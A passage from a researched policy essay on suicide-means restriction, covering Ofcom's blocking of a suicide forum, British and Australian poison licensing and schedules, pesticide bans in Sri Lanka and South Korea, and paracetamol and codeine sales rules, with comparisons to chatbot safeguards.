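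The provider then improved its own block, which removed the legal basis for a court order. A court can order a block only while a provider is still failing to comply, and this provider's unpaid fine was not enough to justify one. On July 20, Ofcom (2026) announced that the vast majority of British users could no longer reach the forum and that Ofcom had exhausted its powers. Campaigners condemned the outcome (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits*). Ofcom and the government are now considering stronger powers.

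The case took 15 months and produced a real barrier, but the provider controls it. Major search engines also removed their links to the forum, which probably protects a different group, people who would have found it by chance. Such encounters are common. *Exposure to, and searching for, information about suicide and self-harm* (Mars, Heron and colleagues, 2015) reports that 11.9% of 3,946 British 21-year-olds surveyed had come across a site or chatroom that discussed self-harm or suicide.

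Whether the block saved lives is unknown, because Ofcom reports who can reach the forum but not the number of deaths or injuries before and after. The closest evidence is an American study, *Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death*, which compared searches for such sites with suicide deaths from 2010 to 2021 and found that the two were related. The sites may have contributed to the deaths, or people already at high risk may have been more likely to look for them. Research on individual users is less clear. According to *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, the type of forum people visit, whether it promotes suicide or tries to prevent it, does not seem to predict their suicidal thoughts or behavior.

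Ofcom's *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the wider Act's child safety duties took effect. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Jeremy Wright, a former minister who helped to design the law, argued that the lack of change might mean harms are multiplying as fast as protection. He also thought that Ofcom could do more with its existing powers. Ofcom's finding covers many kinds of content on many services, so it is weak evidence about the effect of blocking a single forum.

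Regulating websites also has a drawback similar to over-refusal. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) describes critics' complaints that the Act leads platforms to remove too much and discourages small, low-risk forums. The government estimated that 80% of the 25,000 British providers within the Act's scope have fewer than ten employees. If volunteers close a small peer-support group because they fear the rules, people in crisis lose a place to talk.

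### The objection that the information is available anyway

A determined person can often find the same facts elsewhere, as the searches of 2014 suggest, and this is a common argument against all these restrictions. But information that stays available can still vary in how easily a person finds and understands it, how closely it fits their circumstances, and whether it comes with encouragement.

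The Vienna guidelines are the best reply, because they made nothing secret. Everyone in the city knew about the subway, and it ran as before. If the guidelines caused the fall in suicides, they did so by changing how often and how vividly people read about something they already knew.

In other cases, few people knew the information until somebody spread it. *Suicide epidemics*, a study of how newly emerging methods affect suicide rates, notes that the media and the internet have been crucial in making such methods known. Researchers who interviewed survivors of one method found that nearly all had heard of it from the press, which had also portrayed it favorably. *Priorities for suicide prevention* (Biddle, Derges and colleagues, 2016) reports that roughly a quarter of 248 young adults who had attempted suicide had never used the internet for anything related to it, which weakens the claim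 that people were already looking for the information and would have found it anyway.

The evidence on how ease of access affects the use of information comes mostly from clicks on search results. Onie and colleagues cite research in which people were, on average, twice as likely to click on a result as on the one directly below it. If that pattern held down the list, the fourth result would get an eighth as many clicks as the first, even with every page still available. Moving a harmful page down the list should reduce the number of people who read it, but no search study described here followed readers long enough to count injuries. The evidence on ease of access is stronger for the products themselves, because researchers have been able to count deaths after access changed.

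There is more support for limiting encouragement, although the press studies cannot isolate its effect. A sensational article may describe a method, invite sympathy and occupy the front page, and the Vienna guidelines aimed to reduce such coverage as a whole. British law does distinguish encouragement from information alone, since the suicide offence requires an intention to encourage or assist.

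There is least evidence about personal tailoring, the feature that most distinguishes a chatbot from a web page. No ethics board would let researchers give harmful advice tailored to a suicidal person, but the Australian advertising trial did test tailored help. It sent half the visitors to pages designed for their age group. About 21% of those visitors engaged with the site, compared with 25% of those who saw a general page. Matching a page to an age group is far cruder than basing a reply on an hour of conversation, so the trial is weak evidence of how much a chatbot could help or harm.

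The objection is therefore strongest against a model that refuses to repeat a product's printed warning, and much weaker against one that refuses to tailor a plan to the user's circumstances or to make self-harm seem reasonable. This favors the partial answers described earlier.

### From published text to private conversation

Figures from the press do not transfer directly to chatbots, so the 30% rise after news reports is not an estimate of the harm that a model prevents by refusing a question. A newspaper shows the same story to a whole city on the same day, and part of its influence may come from the story's prominence and the sense that everyone is talking about it, whereas a chatbot's reply has one reader. Chatbots still reach a very large audience, one person at a time. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) finds that two thirds of British adults use chatbots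 and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

Search is a closer comparison because the user is alone and has asked for something. A crisis banner in a chatbot is almost the same as a search engine's helpline notice, so the banner by itself will probably have a similarly small effect. A chatbot has the advantage that it can follow the banner with a partial answer, whereas a search engine usually leaves other results below its notice.

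Conversation with a chatbot could do more good or more harm than any of the older media. People with suicidal thoughts like online help that is immediate, informal and anonymous, according to *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients*, and some find the formal kind impersonal. A chatbot can offer all three qualities, so it might keep someone talking when a phone number would not, or it might agree with a hopeless person for hours. The studies of newspapers and search engines did not test either possibility.

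The practical lessons about control probably carry over better. Austrian guidelines seem to have worked best where news publishers cooperated. A few companies run the most popular chatbots, so similar cooperation is possible. An open-weight model on a private computer is more like the overseas forum, but it has no provider who can block access.

The results will be harder to measure than in Vienna, where anyone could compare newspaper coverage with the number of incidents on the subway. Only the user and the company can see private conversations with an AI. Developers could help by introducing a new safeguard in some regions before others and publishing the dates. Researchers could then compare poisonings and deaths before and after the change, using the other regions as a control, which Vienna did not have.

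## Poison schedules, registers and bans

Britain and Australia control the sale of poisons through scheduling, which means sorting substances into legal classes, each with its own conditions of sale. A shopkeeper who stocks a scheduled substance looks up its class and follows the conditions, without having to work out how dangerous it is.

### From the village shop to the licensed buyer

Until the mid-nineteenth century, British law put almost no limits on who could sell poison. *Free Trade in Poisons*, a short report from 1847, describes a manslaughter trial in which a witness testified that shops in Guildford sold an opium medicine alongside cheese and candles. It also describes a police superintendent who went in disguise to a village shop and asked for arsenic, which was then a common rat poison. The shopkeeper weighed it on the scales she used for coffee. She said she didn't label poisons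 "poison" because she couldn't write and the word would frighten people.

Parliament passed the Arsenic Act in 1851, amid growing concern about accidental and deliberate poisonings. Sellers had to record each sale in a register with the buyer's name, address and purpose, and the buyer had to sign it. If the seller didn't know the buyer, a witness who knew them both had to be present. Sellers also had to color most of the arsenic they sold in small quantities, so that people would notice it in food.

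The register and the witness could deter a poisoner, and the color could warn his victim or a cook who had picked up the wrong packet. *Medical Jurisprudence and Toxicology*, an 1830s medical commentary on an earlier proposal to color arsenic, objected that poisoning came from "a corrupt moral sense" that no law could reach. Coloring partly answers that objection because, although it could not change a poisoner's motive, it could still foil an attempt without anyone knowing what the buyer intended.

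Seven years after the Act, about 20 people in Bradford died and more than 200 fell ill because a wholesale chemist's shop had mistakenly supplied arsenic to a sweet maker who wanted a harmless powder. A register of buyers could not have prevented this, because nobody involved thought they were handling poison.

The Pharmacy Act 1868 put more of the responsibility on the seller. Only qualified pharmacists and druggists could sell the poisons on a statutory list, and they had to label them. Compliance was imperfect. In 1898 *New Appliances and Things Medical*, a product review column, reported that a rat poison sent in for review contained arsenic without the color the law required. One product can't show how common such violations were, but the manufacturer evidently saw no risk in sending it to a medical journal.

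The Pharmacy and Poisons Act 1933 created a two-part Poisons List and a Poisons Board to advise the government, and the Poisons Act 1972 kept both. The BRC, the trade association for British retailers, explains that only pharmacies could sell the more dangerous poisons, listed in Part 1, and they had to keep a register. Other shops could sell Part 2 poisons if they were on the local authority's list of approved sellers.

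The *Deregulation Act 2015* abolished the Poisons Board and the local lists of sellers, and introduced a licence for buyers instead. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Poisons and chemicals* describes the change as part of a government initiative to cut bureaucracy. Shops no longer had to register and pay a fee every year, but home users of the most dangerous substances faced more bureaucracy because they now had to apply to the Home Office, the interior ministry, for a licence. Owning these substances without one became a crime.

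### Who decides what goes on a list

Since 2015, British ministers have been able to change the lists of poisons and explosives precursors (chemicals that can be used to make explosives) by regulation. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* (2023) describes how they did this most recently. After the 2017 terrorist attacks in Manchester and London, officials reviewed the law for gaps, gathered scientific evidence on the risk from particular chemicals, and consulted the public for twelve weeks before adding substances to the lists.

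The memorandum gives no formula for how dangerous a substance must be before it goes on a list. The process began as a response to terrorism, and the Home Office's counter-terrorism officials still oversee the Act, so a chemical that people mainly use to harm themselves may get less attention than one that could be used in a bomb.

Rat poison falls under a different regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, which applies a different test. In November 2026 Terry Jermy, a member of Parliament, asked whether the agency might end sales of one common type to the public. The minister Stephen Timms replied on December 4 that the agency was assessing whether enough suitable alternatives now exist, and that it would consider further restrictions (Jermy and Timms, *Rodenticides*, 2026). Under this test, a product can be withdrawn from public sale because suitable alternatives have become available,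 even if it is no more dangerous than before.

Australia puts medicines, pesticides and household chemicals on one national list, the Poisons Standard. A senior health official, or someone acting for them, decides where each substance belongs, usually with advice from expert committees. The decision-maker must consider the substance's risks and benefits, toxicity, uses, packaging and labeling, and potential for abuse. Outsiders can apply for a change, which leads to a public consultation. *Application to amend the Poisons Standard (March 2026)* (2026), from the national medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), is an example of such a consultation.

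| Australian schedule | Name of the class | Main condition of sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pharmacy medicine | Sold mainly in pharmacies |
| 3 | Pharmacist-only medicine | A pharmacist must be involved, but no prescription |
| 4 | Prescription-only medicine | Prescription |
| 5 | Caution | Ordinary shops, with simple warnings and suitable packaging |
| 6 | Poison | Ordinary shops, with strong warnings and distinctive packaging |
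| 7 | Dangerous poison | Specialist or authorized users only |
| 8 | Controlled drug | Strict limits on supply and possession |
| 9 and 10 | Prohibited substances | No sale to the public |

Schedule 1 of Australia's poisons list is empty. The states and territories give the list legal force through their own laws, which can be much older than the list. New South Wales did not replace its 1966 poisons law until November 5, 2026, according to NSW Health's *Frequently asked questions on the new Medicines, Poisons and Therapeutic Goods legislation*.

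Schedules 5 and 6 are the most relevant to an ordinary household. They regulate labels and packaging, so anyone can still buy the product, but it comes with a warning and often a child-resistant cap. This helps misinformed buyers and parents, but probably not someone in crisis. Britain also requires hazard labels on household chemicals, under rules separate from the Poisons Act, which mostly controls sellers and buyers.

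### Buying a regulated poison in Britain

The main guide for British sellers is the Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* (2014), last revised on March 27, April 8 and April 24, 2026. Its change log includes a new list of exempt poisons and, for April 24, a "change of requirements for all poisons act substances", with no further details. The Home Office also updated its guide for buyers, *Explosives precursors and poisons licences* (2014), on April 24, but the newest entry in that log is only advice for applicants to check their junk mail. The sale described here follows the sellers' guide as it stood in August 2024. Business Companion, a website that explains trading law to businesses, still described the same core checks in July 2026.

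In British law, a regulated substance is a listed poison or explosives precursor that a member of the public may buy only with a licence. An amateur potter who needs one applies online to the Home Office weeks before she visits a shop, pays £39.50, and states which substance she wants, how much, and why. The Home Office and the police then check her criminal record and health, in a process modeled on the one for firearms.

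The Home Office refuses many applicants who want a strong cleaner. According to its *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors*, it automatically refuses anyone whose purpose has a safer alternative, and it keeps the fee. Such purposes include unblocking pipes and most other cleaning. An applicant can ask for a review within 28 days under *The Control of Poisons and Explosives Precursors Regulations 2015*.

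If the potter gets a licence, it lasts for up to three years. The *Poisons Act 1972* allows the Home Office to attach conditions under which it can change, suspend or revoke the licence sooner. She must tell the Home Office immediately if a change in her mental health, or a new drug or alcohol problem, might affect her safety with the substance.

Only a pharmacist, or someone working under a pharmacist's supervision, can sell a regulated poison to a buyer. The pharmacist asks for the buyer's licence and photo ID and checks that both belong to the buyer. The licence must also cover the substance, its strength and the amount. Earlier purchases are listed on the back, so the pharmacist can see how much of the buyer's allowance is left. The package must carry a label stating that the public's right to own the product is restricted.

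The pharmacist then records the sale on the licence and in a poisons register. The register entry gives the date, the buyer's name and address, the poison, the quantity and the stated purpose. The buyer signs the entry, much as buyers did in 1851. The pharmacy must keep its records for three years.

The pharmacist may ask the customer what she plans to make, but doesn't have to. The *Guidance for Pharmacies selling non-medicinal poisons to the general public* (2015) suggests a conversation to check that a purchase is legitimate. That conversation would also be the best chance to notice that a customer is distressed or has misunderstood what the product is for, so it is a pity it is optional.

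The pharmacist must refuse the sale if the licence has expired, looks altered, belongs to somebody else or doesn't cover the order. Nobody may buy on another person's behalf. The pharmacist should explain how to apply for a licence, which makes the refusal more useful than an unexplained one from a chatbot. The pharmacist may also warn nearby pharmacies, and must report a suspicious attempt to the Home Office within 24 hours, even though no sale took place.

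A business doesn't need a licence for poisons it uses in its work, but the seller still has to record why the business says it needs the poison and get a signature before delivering it.

The procedure is much lighter for reportable substances. Anyone may buy these listed chemicals without a licence, but sellers must report suspicious sales.

| | Regulated poison | Reportable poison |
|---|---|---|
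| Who may sell it to the public | A pharmacist, or staff under a pharmacist's supervision | Any shop |
| Buyer's licence and photo identity | Required | Not required |
| Record of an ordinary sale | On the licence and in the register | No register entry |
| Suspicious sale or attempt | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
| Penalty for buying without a licence | Up to two years in prison, a fine or both | None |

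Neither procedure helps if a substance isn't on a list. The Home Office's 2023 guidance for buyers does not list the bromide salt that gave the American man bromism as a regulated poison, so a British customer would not have needed a licence for it either. Officials list substances with known dangers, and few people were eating this salt when they wrote the list.

### What makes a sale suspicious

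A pharmacist selling a regulated poison can rely mostly on documents, but a shop selling a reportable substance has to rely on its staff's judgment. The Home Office gives staff ten warning signs to look for. The customer may not be the shop's usual type, may seem nervous or avoid conversation, or may not want to say what the product is for. They may order an unusually large amount or a strange combination of products, may not know how to handle the product, or may refuse a weaker version. They may also insist on paying cash, not want to show identification or give a home address, or ask for unusual packing or delivery.

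These signs work best for spotting buyers who have something to hide. The man with bromism or a person in crisis might show none of them, while a shy beginner paying cash for a first project could show several.

The 2015 guidance for pharmacies says that suspicion is "by its very nature, subjective" and that the police will take this into account. Sellers in England and Wales can still be jailed for up to three months if they fail to report. This gives them a reason to report even weak suspicions, and the Home Office tells them to report when they are unsure. The guidance gives no figures for how many reports identify a dangerous buyer and how many concern a harmless one.

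It is also unclear how well the duty covers self-harm. The 2015 guidance defines a suspicious sale as one that may be intended for making explosives or illegal drugs, or for harming the public. Business Companion asks sellers of poisons to consider "any illicit use". Suicide is not a crime in Britain, so a shop assistant who fears for a customer's safety could reasonably wonder whether the law requires a report. The report would go to a system designed for counter-terrorism. A better design would also tell the assistant how to help the customer, for example by offering the number of a crisis line.

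### What the controls achieved

Nobody can say with confidence how many lives the Victorian laws saved. England and Wales began registering deaths nationally only in 1837, and a sensitive test for arsenic had appeared just a year before, so there is little reliable evidence from the years before the Arsenic Act. A successful secret poisoning looked like a natural death. As coroners ordered more tests, recorded poisonings could have risen while real ones fell. The Act also applied everywhere at once, so there was no region without it to compare. A fall in deaths after 1851 could reflect the law, better policing or a shift to other poisons.

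Modern pesticide bans provide much better evidence. In Sri Lanka the suicide rate rose eightfold between 1950 and 1995, to 47 per 100,000 people, and many of those who died had taken pesticides that farming families kept at home. The government restricted the most toxic class of pesticides in 1995 and another insecticide in 1998. By 2005 the rate had halved. David Gunnell, an epidemiologist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues reported in 2007 that Sri Lanka had 19,769 fewer suicides in the ten years after 1995 than in the ten years before.

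The researchers compared the national trend in suicides with the dates of the bans and with trends in other possible causes, including unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war. None of these other trends matched the fall in suicides, so the bans are the most likely explanation. But a comparison of national trends cannot rule out causes the researchers didn't measure, and better hospital care may have helped.

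Some substitution occurred after the first Sri Lankan ban. Darren Roberts and colleagues found in 2003 that deaths from a less restricted insecticide rose, then fell once the government withdrew that product too. Regulators therefore have to watch for substitution after a ban and be ready to restrict other products.

Sri Lanka phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011, with little substitution of other suicide methods. Duleeka Knipe and colleagues reported in 2017 that pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 people between 2011 and 2015, while suicides by all other methods rose from 9.9 to 10.1. Even if substitution caused that entire increase, it offset only about 5% of the reduction. The share could be higher if suicides by other methods would have fallen without the bans.

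South Korea stopped renewing the registration of a widely used weedkiller in 2011 and ended its sale in 2012. Eun Shil Cha and colleagues (2016) used the trend from 2003 to 2011 to estimate how many pesticide suicides the country would have had in 2013 without the ban. The actual number was 847 (37%) lower, with an uncertainty range of 180 to 1,533. Suicides by other methods also fell over the same period, which makes it unlikely that many people switched to those methods. It also means that something besides the ban was reducing suicides, and that could account for part of the 847.

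These bans could save lives even without preventing suicide attempts. People who substituted one pesticide for another could still benefit, because the products left on sale were less dangerous. Sri Lankan hospitals continued to treat many people who had poisoned themselves with pesticides, but far more of them survived. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

The evidence suggests that these pesticide bans did not reduce harvests. Gamini Manuweera and colleagues (2008) found no drop in Sri Lankan crop yields after the main bans, and Cha and colleagues found none in South Korea. In both countries farmers could switch to other products. In 2021, by contrast, Sri Lanka suddenly banned imports of synthetic fertilizers and pesticides in general. Rice harvests fell, and the government reversed most of the policy within months. The loss of fertilizer probably caused most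 of the decline, so the episode is weak evidence about pesticides alone, but it shows the danger of banning a whole category before people have an alternative.

A similar ban would save fewer lives in a country where pesticides cause few deaths. The large effects in Sri Lanka and South Korea depended on a dangerous product that was common in rural homes and involved in a large share of suicides. A ban would still protect people whichever chatbot they asked, and even if they never asked one.

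### The cost of treating every buyer alike

A ban, a dye and a child-resistant cap don't depend on the buyer's intentions, so nobody can get past them with a convincing story and nobody is singled out for looking nervous. A licence is a partial exception because the Home Office considers the applicant's purpose. But it does this only once, and it has time and can check records that neither a shop assistant nor a chatbot can access.

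These controls burden lawful users. Most of the 118 people and organizations that answered the Home Office's online consultation before the 2023 changes were members of the public, licence holders or professional users. Many of them objected to a plan to cap the strength of explosives precursors even for people with a licence, because they thought it would hurt licence holders without making anyone safer. The Home Office agreed that it could achieve its aim in a more proportionate way and dropped the cap.

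The department estimated that its remaining changes would cost about £600,000 over ten years (range £100,000 to £1.2 million), mostly to businesses. It put no figure on the benefits. The British government normally values preventing one road death at roughly £2 million, so by that standard the changes would be worthwhile if they prevented a single death in a decade. The estimate leaves out costs that are hard to price, such as someone giving up a hobby. The department must publish its first review of the results before October 2028.

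Licensing also has drawbacks for health and privacy. Licence holders have to report a decline in their mental health to the department that can take the licence away. Some may therefore delay seeing a doctor, which would work against the rule's aim of keeping people safe.

After several deaths involving one reportable substance, a coroner asked the British government about stricter regulation. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that making the substance a regulated poison would require every member of the public who wanted it to hold a licence (Jarvis, 2026). This could burden businesses and consumers who use it lawfully, and would criminalise unlicensed buyers, including people who were suicidal. Most of the harmful purchases came from overseas sellers, whom British law does not reach.

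Jarvis wrote that the Home Office and the health department were still considering whether more regulation would be effective and proportionate. His second point is a strong argument against extending the licence unchanged, because a person in crisis who fears prosecution has one more reason not to ask for help. But Parliament chose to create the offence for the buyer, and it could write a narrower rule. If the law put the duty only on the seller, as it does when a pharmacy sells painkillers, a person in crisis might be refused but would not have committed a crime by asking.

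## Pharmacy-only sale and pack limits: what happened to poisonings

Researchers know more about the effects of sales laws for paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) than for any other painkiller. Paracetamol is safe in ordinary use, but an overdose can destroy the liver. The antidote works best when given early, so anyone who has taken too much needs medical help at once, even if they feel well.

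### Quantity, delay and conversation

A smaller pack leaves fewer tablets in the house, which helps when a person in crisis takes whatever is there. With a cap on each purchase or a longer trip to buy the product, getting more takes longer, and the crisis may ease in the meantime. A trained seller can ask what the medicine is for, notice that something is wrong, and suggest a safer product or a source of help. Of these measures, only the conversation with the seller depends on someone understanding the buyer, and it is the one most likely to have helped the man with bromism.

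Pharmacy-only sale means that only pharmacies may sell a product, under a pharmacist's supervision. This always limits where people can buy the product, but whether it leads to a useful conversation depends on the pharmacist.

| Rule | Smaller quantity | Delay | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1998: smaller paracetamol packs | Yes | Only if the shop limits packs per sale | Possible in a pharmacy |
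| Denmark, 2013: smaller paracetamol packs in pharmacies | Yes | A larger pack needs a prescription | Possible |
| Sweden, 2015: paracetamol tablets back in pharmacies | No | A longer trip for some buyers | Possible |
| Australia, 2018: codeine on prescription | Decided by the doctor | A medical appointment | With a doctor |
| Australia, 2020: slow-release paracetamol from a pharmacist | No | Very little | Pharmacist must take part |
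| United States, 2006: pseudoephedrine log | Yes | Daily and monthly caps | Identity check, but no required questions |

Quantity and delay matter because many overdoses are impulsive. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) describes interviews with 60 people treated at an Oxford hospital after larger paracetamol overdoses. In just over half the cases, the tablets were already in the home. Half of the patients had acted within an hour of first thinking about overdosing, and only seven had considered it for more than a week.

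Almost all the patients said they would still have taken an overdose if the packs had been smaller. Pack limits could still help, because the patients might have taken less and suffered less harm. Of the 29 patients who had noticed the printed warning on the pack, 23 said it made no difference and six said it had strengthened their decision.

### Britain's 1998 pack limits

In September 1998 Britain reduced the size of paracetamol and aspirin packs sold without a prescription. Pharmacies could still sell packs twice as large as those in other shops. The law let people buy much more than one pack at a time, so the government agreed a stricter voluntary limit on each purchase with manufacturers and retailers.

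*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before the law and compares it with what happened afterwards. It covered deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2009 in which paracetamol was the only drug and the coroner recorded suicide or an undetermined cause. After the law, there were an estimated 17 fewer deaths per quarter than projected, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 25. This is a 43% reduction, or 765 fewer deaths over 11 years and three months. Including accidental poisonings raises the estimate to 990.

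For the projection, the researchers assumed that deaths would have kept rising for all those years without the law. When they assumed no further rise, the reduction was 35%. Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning fell by 61%, but this result was no longer statistically significant under the more cautious assumption. The fall in actual transplants was too small to distinguish from chance.

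*Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) had already questioned whether the law caused the fall in deaths. The death rate from paracetamol poisoning peaked at 8.8 per million in 1997, the year before the law, and fell to about 5.3 by 2004. Deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants followed a similar trend, so something other than the law may have been reducing drug deaths in general.

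Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that the law also covered aspirin, so a fall in aspirin deaths could be further evidence that it worked. They also noted that doctors were prescribing newer antidepressants that are less toxic in overdose. Both are good answers, and the fact that Gunnell later co-authored work with Hawton does not weaken them. Morgan and colleagues' own figures also give the law some support. When it took effect, paracetamol deaths fell more sharply than either non-drug suicides or deaths from compound products containing paracetamol, many of which were prescription-only.

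The timing is harder to explain. Manufacturers began changing their packs about nine months before the law took effect. When Hawton and colleagues moved the starting point of their analysis to January 1998, they still found a significant reduction in deaths but no sudden drop. The sudden drop in their original analysis had been their best evidence against gradual causes such as better hospital care.

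Scotland had the same law, yet Buckley and Gunnell cite two studies that found no change there. *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* reports that paracetamol poisoning still causes about 5,800 hospital admissions a year in Scotland. Scotland has roughly a tenth of the population of England and Wales, so a modest fall in deaths could go unnoticed, but a sustained fall of 43% would probably have shown up.

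The size of overdoses is better evidence of how the law worked. *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, an earlier study by Hawton's team, found that large paracetamol overdoses fell by 20% in the second and third years after the change. The number of people who came to hospital in Oxford after a non-fatal overdose did not fall, averaging 567 a year before the law and 602 afterwards. If people took overdoses about as often but took fewer tablets, the quantity limit worked as intended. The law therefore probably saved lives, though the number is much less certain than the figure of 765 suggests.

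Other British studies did find fewer admissions. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (2025), an overview of systematic reviews, reports reductions of 11% to 31% in five of six studies but mixed evidence on deaths. Most of those studies followed patients for only a year or two. Admissions can also fall while hospital visits stay level, if more patients are well enough to go home.

An even smaller pack does not guarantee a smaller overdose. Ireland's 2001 law set limits a quarter below Britain's and allowed only one pack per sale. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* notes that calls to the Irish poison center suggested smaller overdoses in the first two years. But Gunnell and colleagues found no significant difference in the typical amount taken when they compared 4,858 English cases with 3,509 Irish ones from 2002 to 2007. Irish patients had used more packs. Without sales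 data, the researchers couldn't tell whether shops had ignored the one-pack rule or households had bought packs more often.

### Denmark, Sweden and Norway

Denmark reduced the size of the painkiller packs that pharmacies could sell without a prescription on September 30, 2013. Danish researchers examined hospital admissions nationwide from 2002 to 2015 and found an immediate 18.5% fall in poisonings with non-opioid painkillers. Cases in which blood tests indicated liver injury fell by 27%, and those with signs of liver failure by 40%. A quantity limit should reduce severe cases more sharply, as happened here. However, poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the rule didn't cover, fell by a similar amount, so some of the improvement probably had another cause.

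A smaller comparison at one Danish university hospital also found a decline. Admissions for paracetamol poisoning fell from 156 in the year before the rule to 92 in a year-long period four years after it, and the share involving large amounts fell from 29% to 13%. Comparing two years at one hospital cannot separate the rule's effect from that of other changes, such as greater public awareness of the danger.

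Denmark had also stopped sales of these painkillers to people under 18. Admissions among those aged 10 to 17 fell by 17% after that rule, although the researchers again warned that they could not prove the rule caused the fall. Shops can check a customer's age more easily than they can judge someone's state of mind, but an age check can't protect teenagers from painkillers a parent has already bought.

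In November 2009, Sweden began allowing supermarkets and other shops to sell paracetamol. In *Increased availability of paracetamol in Sweden and incidence of paracetamol poisoning* (2017), Gedeborg, Svennblad and colleagues combined blood tests with hospital and death records and found that poisonings rose from 11.5 per 100,000 people in 2009 to 16.2 in 2013. Poisonings had been falling in the two years before the change. About 85% of the poisonings were intentional. The increase was gradual and did not appear to depend on how much paracetamol people bought.

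Most of the additional cases seem to have been mild. Cases with high blood levels of the drug rose by only 12.6%, cases with the highest levels stayed stable, and the share of patients who died within 30 days remained at 3.2%. Part of the increase may have come from doctors recording the diagnosis more often, which would look much like a rise in mild poisonings. Counting cases from hospital diagnoses and death records gave a total 44% lower than the researchers' broader definition in 2009, but only 23% lower in 2013.

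Rolf Gedeborg, who led the research at Sweden's medicines regulator, told The Local (2015) that many of these poisonings were impulsive acts connected with the drug's availability. On November 1, 2015, Sweden again restricted the sale of ordinary paracetamol tablets to pharmacies. Supermarkets could keep selling soluble forms because, Gedeborg said, tablets accounted for most of the self-harm.

It is difficult to tell how much the reversal helped. Nine years later, the Swedish Poisons Information Centre's *Annual Report 2024* still describes paracetamol as by far the most common drug in poisonings. Calls about self-harm among girls aged 10 to 19 had risen by more than 50% since 2019, which could hide a benefit from the sales rule. A fair test would compare the trend just before and after November 2015, as Gedeborg and colleagues did for 2009.

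Norway also allowed shops to sell paracetamol, but *A one-year observational study of all hospitalized and fatal acute poisonings* found no significant change in hospital-treated paracetamol poisonings in Oslo, although national sales rose by 26%. Norway and Sweden had the same maximum pack size, so pack size can't explain why their results differed. Oslo is only one city, and most people there already lived near a pharmacy, so supermarket sales may have added little to their access to paracetamol.

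Comparisons between countries are less informative than any of these studies. In a survey of poison centers in 21 European countries, the share of calls about paracetamol did not differ significantly between countries with and without pack limits. Counting calls would miss a reduction in the size of overdoses, which is the benefit the British research supports best.

### What the pharmacist adds

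In June 2020 Australia moved slow-release paracetamol behind the pharmacy counter and required a pharmacist to take part in each sale, a change that nearly isolated the effect of the pharmacist's role. Cairns, Noghrehchi and Buckley studied reports to the New South Wales poison center from February 2017 to August 2022 in *The impact on poisonings of up‐scheduling of modified release paracetamol* (2023). Reports of overdoses with this form averaged 23 a month before the change and 30 afterwards, but neither the level nor the trend shifted significantly when the rule took effect.

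COVID-19 restrictions began at about the same time, and new treatment guidelines may have led more doctors to call the center. These changes could have hidden a small benefit, but probably not a large one. Cairns told InSight+ (2023) that any effect should have appeared by then, because earlier successful changes had reduced poisonings almost immediately.

The disappointing result is easy to understand, because a pharmacist who asks about pain may hear a plausible answer from someone in crisis and have no reason to doubt it. In the Oxford interviews, nearly a third of the people who had bought tablets for an overdose had planned it for less than an hour. Their distress might have been visible at the counter, but Gunnell and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect sales staff to recognize these customers and do much more than refuse an excessive sale.

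Talking to a pharmacist is more likely to help someone who is misinformed than someone who intends to poison themselves. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* (2026), a study of New South Wales hospitals, found higher rates of liver injury and death after accidental poisonings than after intentional ones. Someone who is taking too much for a toothache has no reason to lie about it. The pharmacist can ask what else they have taken, correct the mistake and send them to a dentist. The Australian poison-center study counted intentional poisonings, so it could not measure this benefit.

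The effect of these rules also depends on whether shops follow them. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study from three years after the British law, in which 46% of overdose patients had bought paracetamol against the law's intention or the voluntary limits. Compliance seemed better in the later Oxford interviews, where ten of the 60 patients had tried to buy more than the recommended maximum in one transaction and four had succeeded. One of those sellers was an online pharmacy, which capped its sales after the researchers alerted the medicines regulator. Both samples include only people who went on to take an overdose, so neither can show how often shops break the rules in ordinary sales.

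In February 2025, Australia cut the largest paracetamol packs sold in supermarkets by a fifth and halved the largest packs that pharmacies can sell without a pharmacist's supervision. The TGA said paracetamol overdoses kill about 50 Australians a year and put around 225 in hospital with liver injury. The 2026 study of New South Wales hospitals supports smaller packs to limit impulsive overdoses and suggests that recent government measures may make large accidental overdoses less likely. It predicts little effect on repeat poisonings, for which it recommends better care after the first poisoning.

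### Codeine on prescription

Australia went much further with codeine, an opioid painkiller that can cause dependence, by making all codeine products prescription-only in February 2018. Poison-center calls about codeine fell by 50.8%, and the use of other drugs that cause dependence did not increase, according to *Over-the-Counter Drug Misuse and Dependence*, which summarizes earlier research. None of the paracetamol studies found as large a fall in total poisonings after a pharmacy or pack-size rule.

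Requiring a prescription does far more than adding a pharmacist to an existing sale. It ends casual purchases, adds the delay of an appointment, and gives the decision to someone who may know the patient's history. It also keeps codeine out of homes where nobody has a continuing need for it, leaving less for others in the household to misuse.

Some people obtained codeine from another source. Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids*, studied 464 general practices in the state of Victoria. In the month after the change, doctors prescribed codeine to an additional 76 people per 10,000. A patient who moves from a shop to a doctor may get better treatment for pain or dependence, so this increase is not necessarily a failure.

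### Pseudoephedrine and organized buyers

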